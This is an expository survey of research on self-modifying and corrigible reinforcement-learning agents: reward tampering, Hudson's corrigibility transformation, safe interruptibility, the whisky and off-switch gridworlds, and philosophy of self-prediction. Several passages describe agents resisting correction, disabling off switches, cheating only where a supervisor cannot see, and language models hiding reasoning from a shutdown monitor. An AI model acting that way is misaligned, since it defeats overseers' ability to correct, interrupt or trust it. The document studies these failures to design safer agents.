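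This fits what we know about when naive and sophisticated choosers agree. The realistic agent discounts geometrically, reliably carries out its best choice, and deals with nobody who responds to the contents of its program. If one of these conditions fails, self-modification can be worthwhile. An agent with present bias would like to change the discount weights that its later selves will use. If the farmer in the harvest example could inspect his neighbour's policy before helping, the neighbour would have reason to install one that returned favours.

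The assumption also rules out caring about change for its own sake, a concern that lowered the chance of keeping one's desires to 2/3 in Gallow's example. Because the agent chooses its action in the world and its modification separately, it never has to accept a change to get something it wants, unlike Gallow's agent with the two buttons.

### Considering or ignoring the next reward function

A realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if that function is wrong. If the designers find a mistake in it, the agent will resist the correction. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have an incentive to freeze it. It may also stop itself from exploring the world through random actions, because these usually lower expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. The chess-playing agent will not alter its utility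 function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for agents that accept corrections. They consider a reward function stored in the agent's environment, where both the agent and its user can change it. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will receive, so it may gain by changing the function, as the hedonistic chess player does.

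Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in his design for the "Gödel machine", a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Everitt and colleagues call this remedy *current-reward-function optimisation*. At each step, the agent judges all the future states it predicts by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by making a later reward function easier to satisfy.

The agent still has to predict what it will do if the function changes. A *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agent expects each later self to pursue whatever reward function it has at that time. It plans by backward induction, so it is a sophisticated chooser. A *TI-ignoring* agent is deliberately designed to be a naive chooser, and plans as if it would make all later choices by its present reward function.

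Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that the only reason a TI-considering agent could have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, that it carries no information about how the world will develop, and that the rewards it assigns depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward functions the agent has later. Under the first and third assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all.

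These assumptions can fail in realistic ways. If others could read the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. If the function carried information, a TI-considering agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

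(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is −1 or +1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

To see how each agent plans, suppose there is one rock and one diamond. If the agent takes the short route past the user, whatever it pushes into the goal area will be there for 10 steps. If it walks round the user, the time falls to 8 steps. If it also makes a detour to flip the diamond setting, the time falls to 6 steps.

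| | Pass the user | Walk round the user | Walk round and flip the diamond setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| TI-considering agent | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring agent | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The standard agent changes the setting so that both stones count in its favour, and collects both. The TI-considering agent predicts that if it passes the user, its later self will collect the diamond, which its present reward function penalises. It therefore avoids the user and collects the rock. The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep collecting rocks whatever happens, so it takes the shortest route. The user corrects it on the way, and it collects the diamond as intended, which scores −10 under the reward function it planned with.

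Everitt and colleagues describe the same results for their grid. But the TI-ignoring agent meets the user only because the route past the user is shorter. It would have missed the correction if the route around the user had been shorter, and it would have changed its own reward function by accident if one of the setting tiles had been on the shortest path.

This indifference lets the user correct the agent, but much the same indifference was a defect in the 2016 paper because an ignorant agent may damage itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

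### What ignoring later changes costs

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may do work that it will later undo. Suppose it has 12 steps, and it takes 3 steps to move a stone into or out of the goal area. The user will correct the agent's reward function after step 6, whatever the agent does. The agent first brings in a rock by the end of step 3. After the correction, it takes the rock out by the end of step 9 and brings in a diamond by the end of step 12. The rock counts against the user's goal at 6 steps and the diamond counts for it at 1, so the user gets 1 − 6 = −5. If the agent had waited for the correction and then brought in the diamond, the user would have got 4.

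A TI-considering agent would do slightly worse for the user here. It can't stop the correction, but it can limit what its later self can do. After bringing in the rock, it could spend steps 4 to 6 pushing the diamond into a corner. Its later self can only push, so it couldn't get the diamond out. The best it could then do is remove the rock, and the agent would get 6 instead of 5 by its first reward function. The theorem about preserving the reward function doesn't rule this out, because the agent doesn't change the function.

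Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that tries to learn what the user wants and treats corrections as evidence. Suppose this agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Guessing now gives the user 10 if the agent is right and −5 if it is wrong, for an average of 2.5. Waiting guarantees 4, so the agent waits. If it could reach the user sooner, it would go there first. Here too, the value of information gives the agent a reason to seek corrections.

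However, such an agent may ignore a correction it considers uninformative. It could misjudge this if its designers misdescribed how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants. It might also press the user for information in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn what the user wants but ignore how changes to its learning process would affect its later choices, so the user could replace that process if it went wrong.

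### Paying an agent as if it had refused

A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist or prefer a correction. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) constructs goals that make an agent prefer to accept corrections. In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It can refuse the request or make a detour to press a button that disables all such requests. If designers forbid refusals, the agent has reason to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it has reason to trigger requests on purpose.

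Hudson's method has three steps.

1. Let the agent refuse any update to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to give anything up to prevent a request.
2. For each action, predict the total reward that the original goal would bring if the agent took that action, refused any update, and went on pursuing the original goal.
3. Pay the agent this predicted amount immediately, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Make it care only about this immediate payment.

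Suppose that, under the original goal, going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while pressing the button first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight is worth 10.1 if the agent accepts and 10 if it refuses, and pressing the button is worth at most 9.1. So the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

As with a TI-ignoring agent, the prediction in step 2 is about a later self that may never exist. Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance up to the first request for an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has and, roughly, that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. The method does not discourage ways of blocking updates that have no downside for the agent, so Hudson recommends ensuring that any interference with the update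 channel has at least a slight downside.

Hudson also tried the idea on language models by changing only their instructions. The new instructions greatly reduced how often the models obscured their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

### Agents that are almost optimal

The harmlessness theorem of 2016 assumes perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly optimal. An *ε-optimiser* makes choices whose value is at most ε below the best available. If a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the first step, its expected loss from step t onward, compared with going back to its original policy, can be as large as about

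min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 may tolerate a much larger one later. The second term is the most an agent can lose.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, so the agent starts within 1% of the maximum total of 10. The possible loss grows to about 0.29 at step 11 and 0.82 at step 21, and reaches the full 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent whose losses come close to these limits. It can get 1 or 0 at each step, and each of its policies installs the next on a list. The first 44 policies choose 1, and all the later ones choose 0. Measured from step 1, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted 0.1. From step 45 on, the agent gets nothing. If someone restored the original policy at that point, the agent would get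 1 at each of the next 44 steps.

The loss is possible because the agent has to meet the standard only at the first step. By the proof above, a perfect first choice forces every later policy to be perfect too, but a nearly perfect one lets the policy become much worse in the distant future, because the agent gives that future little weight. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and whose policy was within 0.1 of the best in every situation, could never lose this much.

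Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. By its own standards, it never loses more than ε. But if its designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning easier, they could lose everything they wanted. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε, the agent could lose everything by step 6.

Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step. Its loss from any step onward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, that is 0.2. The limit doesn't grow over time, because the agent protects its slightly wrong utility function as carefully as it would the right one. Tětek and colleagues find similar fixed limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount rate.

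They also recover the 2016 theorem by setting ε to 0, but their version holds only with probability 1. They think the original claim about every sequence of observations is too strong. This disagreement matters only if an agent can observe something it considered impossible. Both papers define beliefs so that this can't happen, so the original claim seems to hold.

The exponential decline is a worst case. The agent in the example has no reason to adopt policies that will fail later, and Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent need not perform so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew its own choices were imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. Their model excludes outside correction, and they see the result as a reason to study how people could provide it.

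### Checking each lesson before learning it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the realistic agent's reasoning to ordinary learning. The agent treats each new experience as a possible self-modification. Before learning from it, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores both using its current estimates of reward and value. It learns from the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. To save time, it skips the check when the reward is close to what it expected.

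In one version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and each rock −1, but a switch makes the agent observe a reward of 10 for each rock. The agent first learns without the switch. When it later discovers the switch, it predicts that learning from the experience would lead it to push rocks. By its current estimates, this is worth less than collecting diamonds, so it discards the experience.

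Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learning agents exploited the faulty rewards, while the new agents eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot tasks, an agent that stopped learning after its initial training did much worse, so the method's success there didn't come simply from preventing further learning.

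If each score is within ε of its true value, the difference between them is off by at most 2ε, so learning from an accepted experience makes the agent at most 2ε worse than it would have been without it. This limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could add up, as with Tětek's agents, although Opryshko and colleagues expect the errors in the two scores to largely cancel out.

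The method also depends on accurate self-prediction and on initial training data that is free of the exploits the agent is supposed to reject. In the main experiments, the agent used the environment's true rules to predict how its copies would behave. In one task, stepping on a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, and the researchers supplied a model of the environment that was unaffected by this illusion.

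An agent may also modify how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that choose such changes by how well they seem to work on limited data. A change may let the agent fit more complicated patterns, including accidental ones, so it can look like an improvement yet make the agent's predictions worse. The paper examines a standard guarantee that learning will succeed wherever the data come from. It proves that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the patterns the agent could ever become able to fit. In the 2016 model, by contrast, the agent already knows what each new policy would do.

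## Later actions that are mistaken, random or overridden

An agent that may later make a mistake, act at random or lose control to someone else has reason to prepare for this, for example by avoiding places where a mistake would do serious harm. A small detail of how an agent learns determines whether it learns to take such precautions.

### Two ways to value what comes next

Let Q(s, a) be an agent's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. The estimate depends on what the agent will do in the next state, s′. One way to value s′ is by the best action available there:

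max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The other is by the actions the agent will in fact take:

Σ_a′ P(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

P(a′ | s′) is a self-prediction, as in the example with two doors. The two values are equal if the agent always takes the best action.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, differ in just this respect. Both start from arbitrary estimates. After the agent takes action a in state s, it gets a reward r, arrives in s′, and revises its estimate:

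- Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]
- Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Sarsa is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. In its rule, a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Sarsa never calculates P(a′ | s′). Instead, over many visits to s′, each action affects the estimate as often as the agent takes it.

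A learning agent sometimes picks an action at random to find out whether it is better than the one that looks best. The probability that it does so is its *exploration rate*, ε. Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including the random steps.

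### The cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (first published in 1998) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to walk from one bottom corner of a grid to the other. A cliff runs along the bottom edge between the two corners. In UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), each move has a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The exploration rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting, as in Weatherwax's (2007) code for the example.

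Q-learning learns to walk along the edge of the cliff. This is the shortest path, and the best one for an agent that never acts at random, but this agent takes one step in ten at random and occasionally falls. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per attempt during learning.

We can see why from a single cell. In the usual grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, the shortest path takes 13 moves. Consider a cell at the cliff's edge with 5 moves left to the goal. For an agent that will make no further slips, the four actions there have these values:

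| Action at the edge | Value |
|---|---|
| Right, towards the goal | −5 |
| Up | −7 |
| Left | −7 |
| Down, off the cliff | −100 − 13 = −113 |

Q-learning values the cell at −5, the best of the four. The agent will in fact go right 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four at random, which gives

0.9 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−5 − 7 − 7 − 113) = −7.8

Allowing for one random step lowers the cell's value by 2.8. The short path crosses ten cells like this, while climbing to the top row and back adds only 4 moves. An agent that expects to keep taking random steps should therefore make the detour.

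Keeping away from the edge is an instrumental subgoal here only because the agent's own actions are unreliable. If the exploration rate gradually falls to zero, both methods eventually take the short path.

### Whisky and gold

In the cliff example, the agent is equally unreliable wherever it goes, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested agents that could make themselves less reliable. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for each step. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but its exploration rate then rises to 0.9, so it mostly moves at random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

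If the agent assumes it will later take the best actions available, drinking the whisky adds 5 to its reward and loses it nothing, because a drunk agent would still do best to walk straight to the gold. If the agent instead predicts the actions it will actually take, it should drink only if staggering would lose it less reward than the 5 it gains plus whatever it would lose by walking around the flask.

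Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network agent based on Q-learning, for a million steps. They also trained a version with Sarsa's update rule. Each result is an average of the best 15 of 20 runs. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it and got more reward.

Rainbow was deliberately set to update its estimates from one step at a time. With three-step updates, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those updates include some of the actions the agent actually took after drinking. Whether the agent learns to avoid the whisky therefore depends on which actions the update includes.

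Leike and colleagues remark that robustness is an instrumental goal, since a more robust agent would usually get more reward. But in their own experiment, the learning rule of Rainbow, a Q-learning agent, gave it no way to discover that staying sober would serve its goal. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described would refuse the whisky, but it knows from the start what each modification would do to its behaviour, while Rainbow has to find out by trying.

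### Making an agent ignore interruptions

People sometimes don't want an agent to plan around what will happen to its later actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Working outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5 per attempt, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

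They propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. When someone interrupts the agent, an *interruption policy* chooses its actions for a while. Let π be the agent's own policy, π_INT the interruption policy, and p the probability of an interruption in the present situation. The agent then takes action a with probability

p × π_INT(a) + (1 − p) × π(a)

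An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to choose as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not.

In the example behind the Sarsa result, an agent with γ = 0.5 can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is. It can earn 1 at every step by also using a second place, but when it is there, an operator may make it take an action that earns 0.

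| | Stay | Use the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 | 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 |
| The operator intervenes at least half the time | 1.8 | At most 1.75 |

Sarsa learns the values in the second row, so it stays where it is and the operator can never intervene. Q-learning values the second place by the best action there, which is still worth 1 a step. The interruption changes which action the agent takes but not what each action leads to, so Q-learning's estimates stay the same in the long run.

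The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the operator always intervened in a particular state, the agent could never learn the results of its own choices there. The chance of an interruption must therefore start below 1, although it may approach 1 over time.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa draws the a′ in the update from the agent's own policy, even if the interruption policy chose the action the agent actually took. They also show that at least one idealised agent, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can have a weaker form of safe interruptibility.

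Leike and colleagues tested interruptions in another of their gridworlds. The agent's path to the goal crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a detour to step on a button. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to use the button, and Rainbow did not.

Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the agent recorded after an interruption. Suppose the agent chooses to go left and the interruption makes it go up, into a wall. If the agent records the result under "left", it learns that going left from that tile often fails, and Q-learning then gives it as much reason to press the button as any other method would. Leike and colleagues had to alter their program to record "up" instead.

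Indifference is also a problem when an interruption is predictable, because an agent that chooses as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare. If someone will switch a robot off at two every morning, we don't want it to resist, but we may well want it to put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong think this could need a completely different solution.

### When the action carried out is not the one chosen

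Whisky and interruptions have the same structure, because in both cases the agent's policy selects one action and another may occur. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent a damaged motor, random exploration, a safety rule that blocks certain moves, or a supervisor who reads the whole policy before deciding whether to let the agent continue.

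The agent could respond to these modifications in two ways. It could steer towards states where they matter less, such as those where nobody is watching or where it has already disabled the off switch. Or it could adjust its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. Langlois and Everitt work out which learning methods give an agent a reason to do either.

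- Q-learning gives it neither reason. The function P_A doesn't appear in the equation that Q-learning solves, so the agent learns the policy that would be best if nothing modified its actions.
- Sarsa has two versions. *Virtual Sarsa* updates with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, like Safe Sarsa, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* updates with the action that actually occurs, so the agent has a reason to avoid states where modifications would cost it reward.
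- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward. They pay no attention to individual steps, so the agent can acquire both reasons.

How a method responds to modifications depends on whether P_A affects the values it learns. Leike and colleagues had attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt show that this is the wrong distinction, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications.

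One test of the four methods used a task in which a supervisor tries to catch cheating. The agent first chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In the simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and cheating by exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

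Langlois and Everitt also used the off-switch gridworld and a smaller version of the whisky gridworld, with 15 runs of each method. The table shows what the agents had learned by the end. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards above and the 10% chance of a switch.

| Method | Choices in the supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Average reward in the supervised task |
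|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality; cheats in both | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality; cheats in both | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation; cheats in both | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality; honest in the simulation, cheats in reality | Yes | No | 2.7 |

The Q-learning agent keeps choosing reality, where the supervisor repeatedly catches it cheating. The Empirical Sarsa agent avoids reality because it expects the supervisor to abort its task there, but it would still try to cheat if it found itself in reality. It accounts for modifications to its later actions but not to the one it is choosing now. An agent that was honest throughout would average 1.8, three times as much.

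The agent trained by evolution strategies earns the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor is watching. Langlois and Everitt therefore suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, even though they earn the least, because their agents cheat where the supervisor can see them, which reveals the flaw in the reward.

None of the methods both avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone. Each method either takes modifications to its actions into account or ignores them, without distinguishing helpful modifications from harmful ones. The designer can sometimes make that distinction, but has to decide in advance how to treat each modification. If the agent records the move it intended and treats the staggering as part of the environment's response, Q-learning learns that whisky is bad for the agent. If the agent records the move that occurred, as Rainbow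 did on the interruption tile, Q-learning ignores the modification.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution. In their example, one action is replaced only if the agent's policy is certain to choose it. For any policy the agent might have, another policy is better given a correct prediction of how the agent will act under the first. The exercise-planning agent discussed earlier had the opposite problem, because two incompatible predictions could each come true.

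### Later tests with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models released in 2025 on text versions of the gridworlds, running 100 episodes in each. The text showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the rewards or explain the symbols.

The average scores with the whisky ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and Çağatan and Zhao call the problem nearly solved. These scores are weak evidence that the models avoided drinking, because the whisky adds 5 and the best average is above the paper's estimated maximum of about 45.

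The off-switch results show that a good safety score can be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden measure of safety, far more than the two GPT models. But it had moved straight onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for something to collect. When the interruption stopped it, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. Its behavior didn't reflect any view about interruptions, so its indifference is unrelated to the kind that Orseau and Armstrong proved for Q-learning.

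Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four other gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) is closer to the original problem. It describes the whisky to its language-model agents only as an "item" worth 5, and they have to learn from experience what makes an action dangerous.

### Should an agent plan around a failing it could avoid?

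An agent can't choose to walk straight when it is drunk, or choose whether an operator will interrupt it. Weakness of will differs from these cases because the later self could do what the plan requires but doesn't.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. The question is whether he should accept an editor's invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, someone else would write an adequate review.

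*Possibilists* say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him and only his own later choices would stop him from completing it. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he should decline, because accepting would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining.

Actualists object that if the invited reviewer follows the possibilist's advice and accepts, the book will go unreviewed. Possibilists object that actualism seems to excuse him from a duty because he wouldn't fulfil it. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he still ought to accept and write the review, even though he ought not to accept. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that both can be true. Holly Goldman defended actualism in 1976 and possibilism in 1978.

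The possibilist resembles Q-learning, which values a state by the best action available there, and the actualist resembles Sarsa. But a possibilist needn't recommend the whisky, because under possibilism an agent should count on what it could do if it chose to, and a drunk agent couldn't reach the gold reliably whatever it chose. Q-learning values a state as if the later self will take the best actions, whether or not it can.

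### Managing oneself without evading responsibility

Actualists and possibilists usually argue about what is right given all the facts, including future ones. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White asks instead what people should do given what they can foresee about themselves. Suppose you ought to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you can tell from past calls that you would probably say something cruel. You could send her an email instead, which would disappoint her a little.

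Suppose a kind call is worth 10, an email 6 and a cruel call 0. If q is the probability that you will be kind if you call, calling has an expected utility of 10q, which is higher than the email's only if q is above 0.6.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić would object to the calculation. On his view, whether you are kind is up to you, so you should settle it by deciding. He calls it "epistemic evasion" to settle it by looking at the evidence, as though your choice were outside your control.

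White agrees that such evasion is possible. He imagines a friend who comes into money and predicts that he will gamble it away, as if the matter were out of his hands. But White denies that predicting a choice always means disowning it. You can doubt that a decision you make now will last through the conversation and still accept that you will be fully responsible for whatever you say. If you can't rely on your decisions, your agency is flawed, and ignoring the evidence won't fix it. This reply seems right, because Marušić's principle would be safe only for people who always keep their resolutions, and they don't need to predict their own choices.

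Marušić also argues that if we let predictions limit what we decide to do, we give a reason weight only to the extent that it is likely to move us. White answers with the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green expects that if he went in to confess, he would walk out again without confessing. It may still be right for him to go in, because a small chance of confessing could matter more than a wasted trip. The prediction changes how likely he should think he is to succeed, but it doesn't weaken his reasons for confessing.

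### Taking advantage of one's own failings

White doesn't accept the expected-utility calculation in every case, however. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he considers telling it now, while it would get a good laugh. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now is worth 2, and telling it later is worth 0. If Pierre has a 10% chance of keeping it for good, staying silent today has an expected utility of 1, so the calculation favours telling it now.

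White thinks this is plainly wrong, and different from sending the email. The reason to send the email is to spare your mother's feelings, which is also a reason to make a kind call, the ideal course. The reason to tell the secret is to get a laugh, and loyalty to the friend had already outweighed that reason. Pierre would be using his own unreliability to get something that a better friend would have to give up.

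White turns this into a rule, the *anti-opportunism constraint*. Let A be the best course of action, B the second-best, and C what happens if you start A and fail to finish it. Some reasons for preferring B to C are also reasons for preferring B to A. Other considerations outweigh these shared reasons in the ideal case, since A is best overall. White says that the shared reasons can't justify choosing B, so you may choose B only if the remaining reasons for preferring it to C are enough to justify the choice.

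With the laugh excluded, telling the secret now is worth 0 to Pierre and staying silent is worth 1, so he should stay silent. But if he expected to blurt the secret out later, when it would do his friend's reputation far more harm, he might be justified in telling it now, because protecting that reputation is also a reason for never telling.

The rule's answer about Professor Procrastinate is neither purely actualist nor purely possibilist. He may decline so that the book gets a review, since that is also a reason to write one himself. If he dislikes the editor, he cannot count the pleasure of turning the editor down as a reason to decline.

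Following the rule can leave an agent with less than it could have had, as Pierre's case shows, and an actualist will ask what Pierre gains by passing up the laugh. White answers by appealing to the attitude people should take to their own faults, rather than to results. The rule also requires more information than expected utility does, because the agent has to know which reasons make up each option's total value. White adds that the rule would exclude nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness, but he finds that view of value implausible.

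A harder case for White is Patty, who is giving up smoking. She keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably start again and a new one would cost $10. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up, so the anti-opportunism constraint allows her reasoning. But keeping the packet makes her more likely to fail. Throwing it away would work as a commitment device. White calls this an *agency-supporting act*, one that improves her chance of doing what she has resolved to do.

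Expected utility may be enough to explain Patty's mistake. If she has an 80% chance of starting again, throwing the packet away costs her $8 on average. If giving up for good is worth $10,000 to her, she should throw it away even if that raises her chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point. White concedes that this makes it hard to test whether we need a second rule. He remains unsure, but is inclined to think that someone trying to give up should put the chance of success ahead of saving money in case of failure, and not only because of the size of the expected gain.

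## Predicting a choice before making it, and trusting a later self by proof

Pierre and Patty predict choices they will face later. An agent might also ask how likely it is to take each option it is considering now. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent shouldn't hold such probabilities while it is still making up its mind, which Levi sums up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

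In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two versions of the claim. The *weak thesis* is that an agent making a choice doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The *strong thesis* is that it doesn't give them probabilities at all. Levi words the weak thesis slightly differently, saying that the agent must not have ruled out any of its options.

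### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi start from the idea that we can infer an agent's probabilities from the bets it would accept. Suppose a bet costs C and pays S if some event happens. If the agent is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, C/S is its *betting rate* for the event. Someone who considers 90 a fair price for a bet that pays 200 has a betting rate of 0.45, which on this view is also the probability they give the event.

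An agent has no meaningful betting rate for its own choice. Suppose it can choose A or B, and B is worth 4 more to it. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain it 5, enough to make A the better choice, so the agent takes the bet and chooses A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but would gain it only 2, so the agent refuses the bet and chooses B. Because its decision depends only on the gain, no ratio can count as its betting rate for A. Spohn concludes that the agent has no probability for A either.

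Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different argument. Suppose the agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a bet that pays S if it chooses a. It now has four options, since it can take or refuse the bet with either choice. At any price below S, its best option is to take the bet and choose a, and even at a price of S no other option is better. Its betting rate for a is therefore 1. If its betting rate is also its probability, it is certain that it will choose a, and by the weak thesis b is no longer an option. Such an agent would never have an irrational option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent assigns probabilities to its own options.

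Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together, and one of them alone, but not the other alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes, and even more willing to change lanes and accelerate, but won't accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Likewise, an agent with any doubt about choosing *a* won't pay S for a bet on that choice that can return at most S. Levi replies that his agent has no such doubt, because it controls both the bet and the choice. If it had to consider the bet without controlling the choice, it wouldn't be deliberating.

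Levi's reply works for the case he describes. But his agent accepts the bet because it can make itself win, so we can't infer from the bet how likely it thought a was beforehand. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no betting rates for its current options, and similarly concludes that we can't always measure probabilities by bets, because offering a bet may change the probability we are trying to measure. Joyce, in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory* (2002), also thinks that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

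Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would, in principle, reveal the probability an agent gives to A. The agent agrees to a bet on A at a certain price without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, or which is more likely, so the agreement gives it no reason to favour or avoid A. Suppose the bet pays 10 and the agent gives A a probability of 0.3. At a price of 3, buying and selling are both worth 0. At a price of 4, buying is worth −1, and at a price of 2, selling is worth −1. An agent that judges the agreement by its worse side will therefore accept only a price of 3, which reveals its probability. Rabinowicz admits that this would be hard to set up, because the agent would usually have some idea which side it would get.

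### Would such probabilities be any use?

Spohn also has a simpler argument, that these probabilities would be useless because the agent takes the option it likes best, however likely it thought it was to do so. Levi agrees that they are useless if the agent can't use them to calculate expected utilities, but he doesn't claim that an agent would be incoherent to have them.

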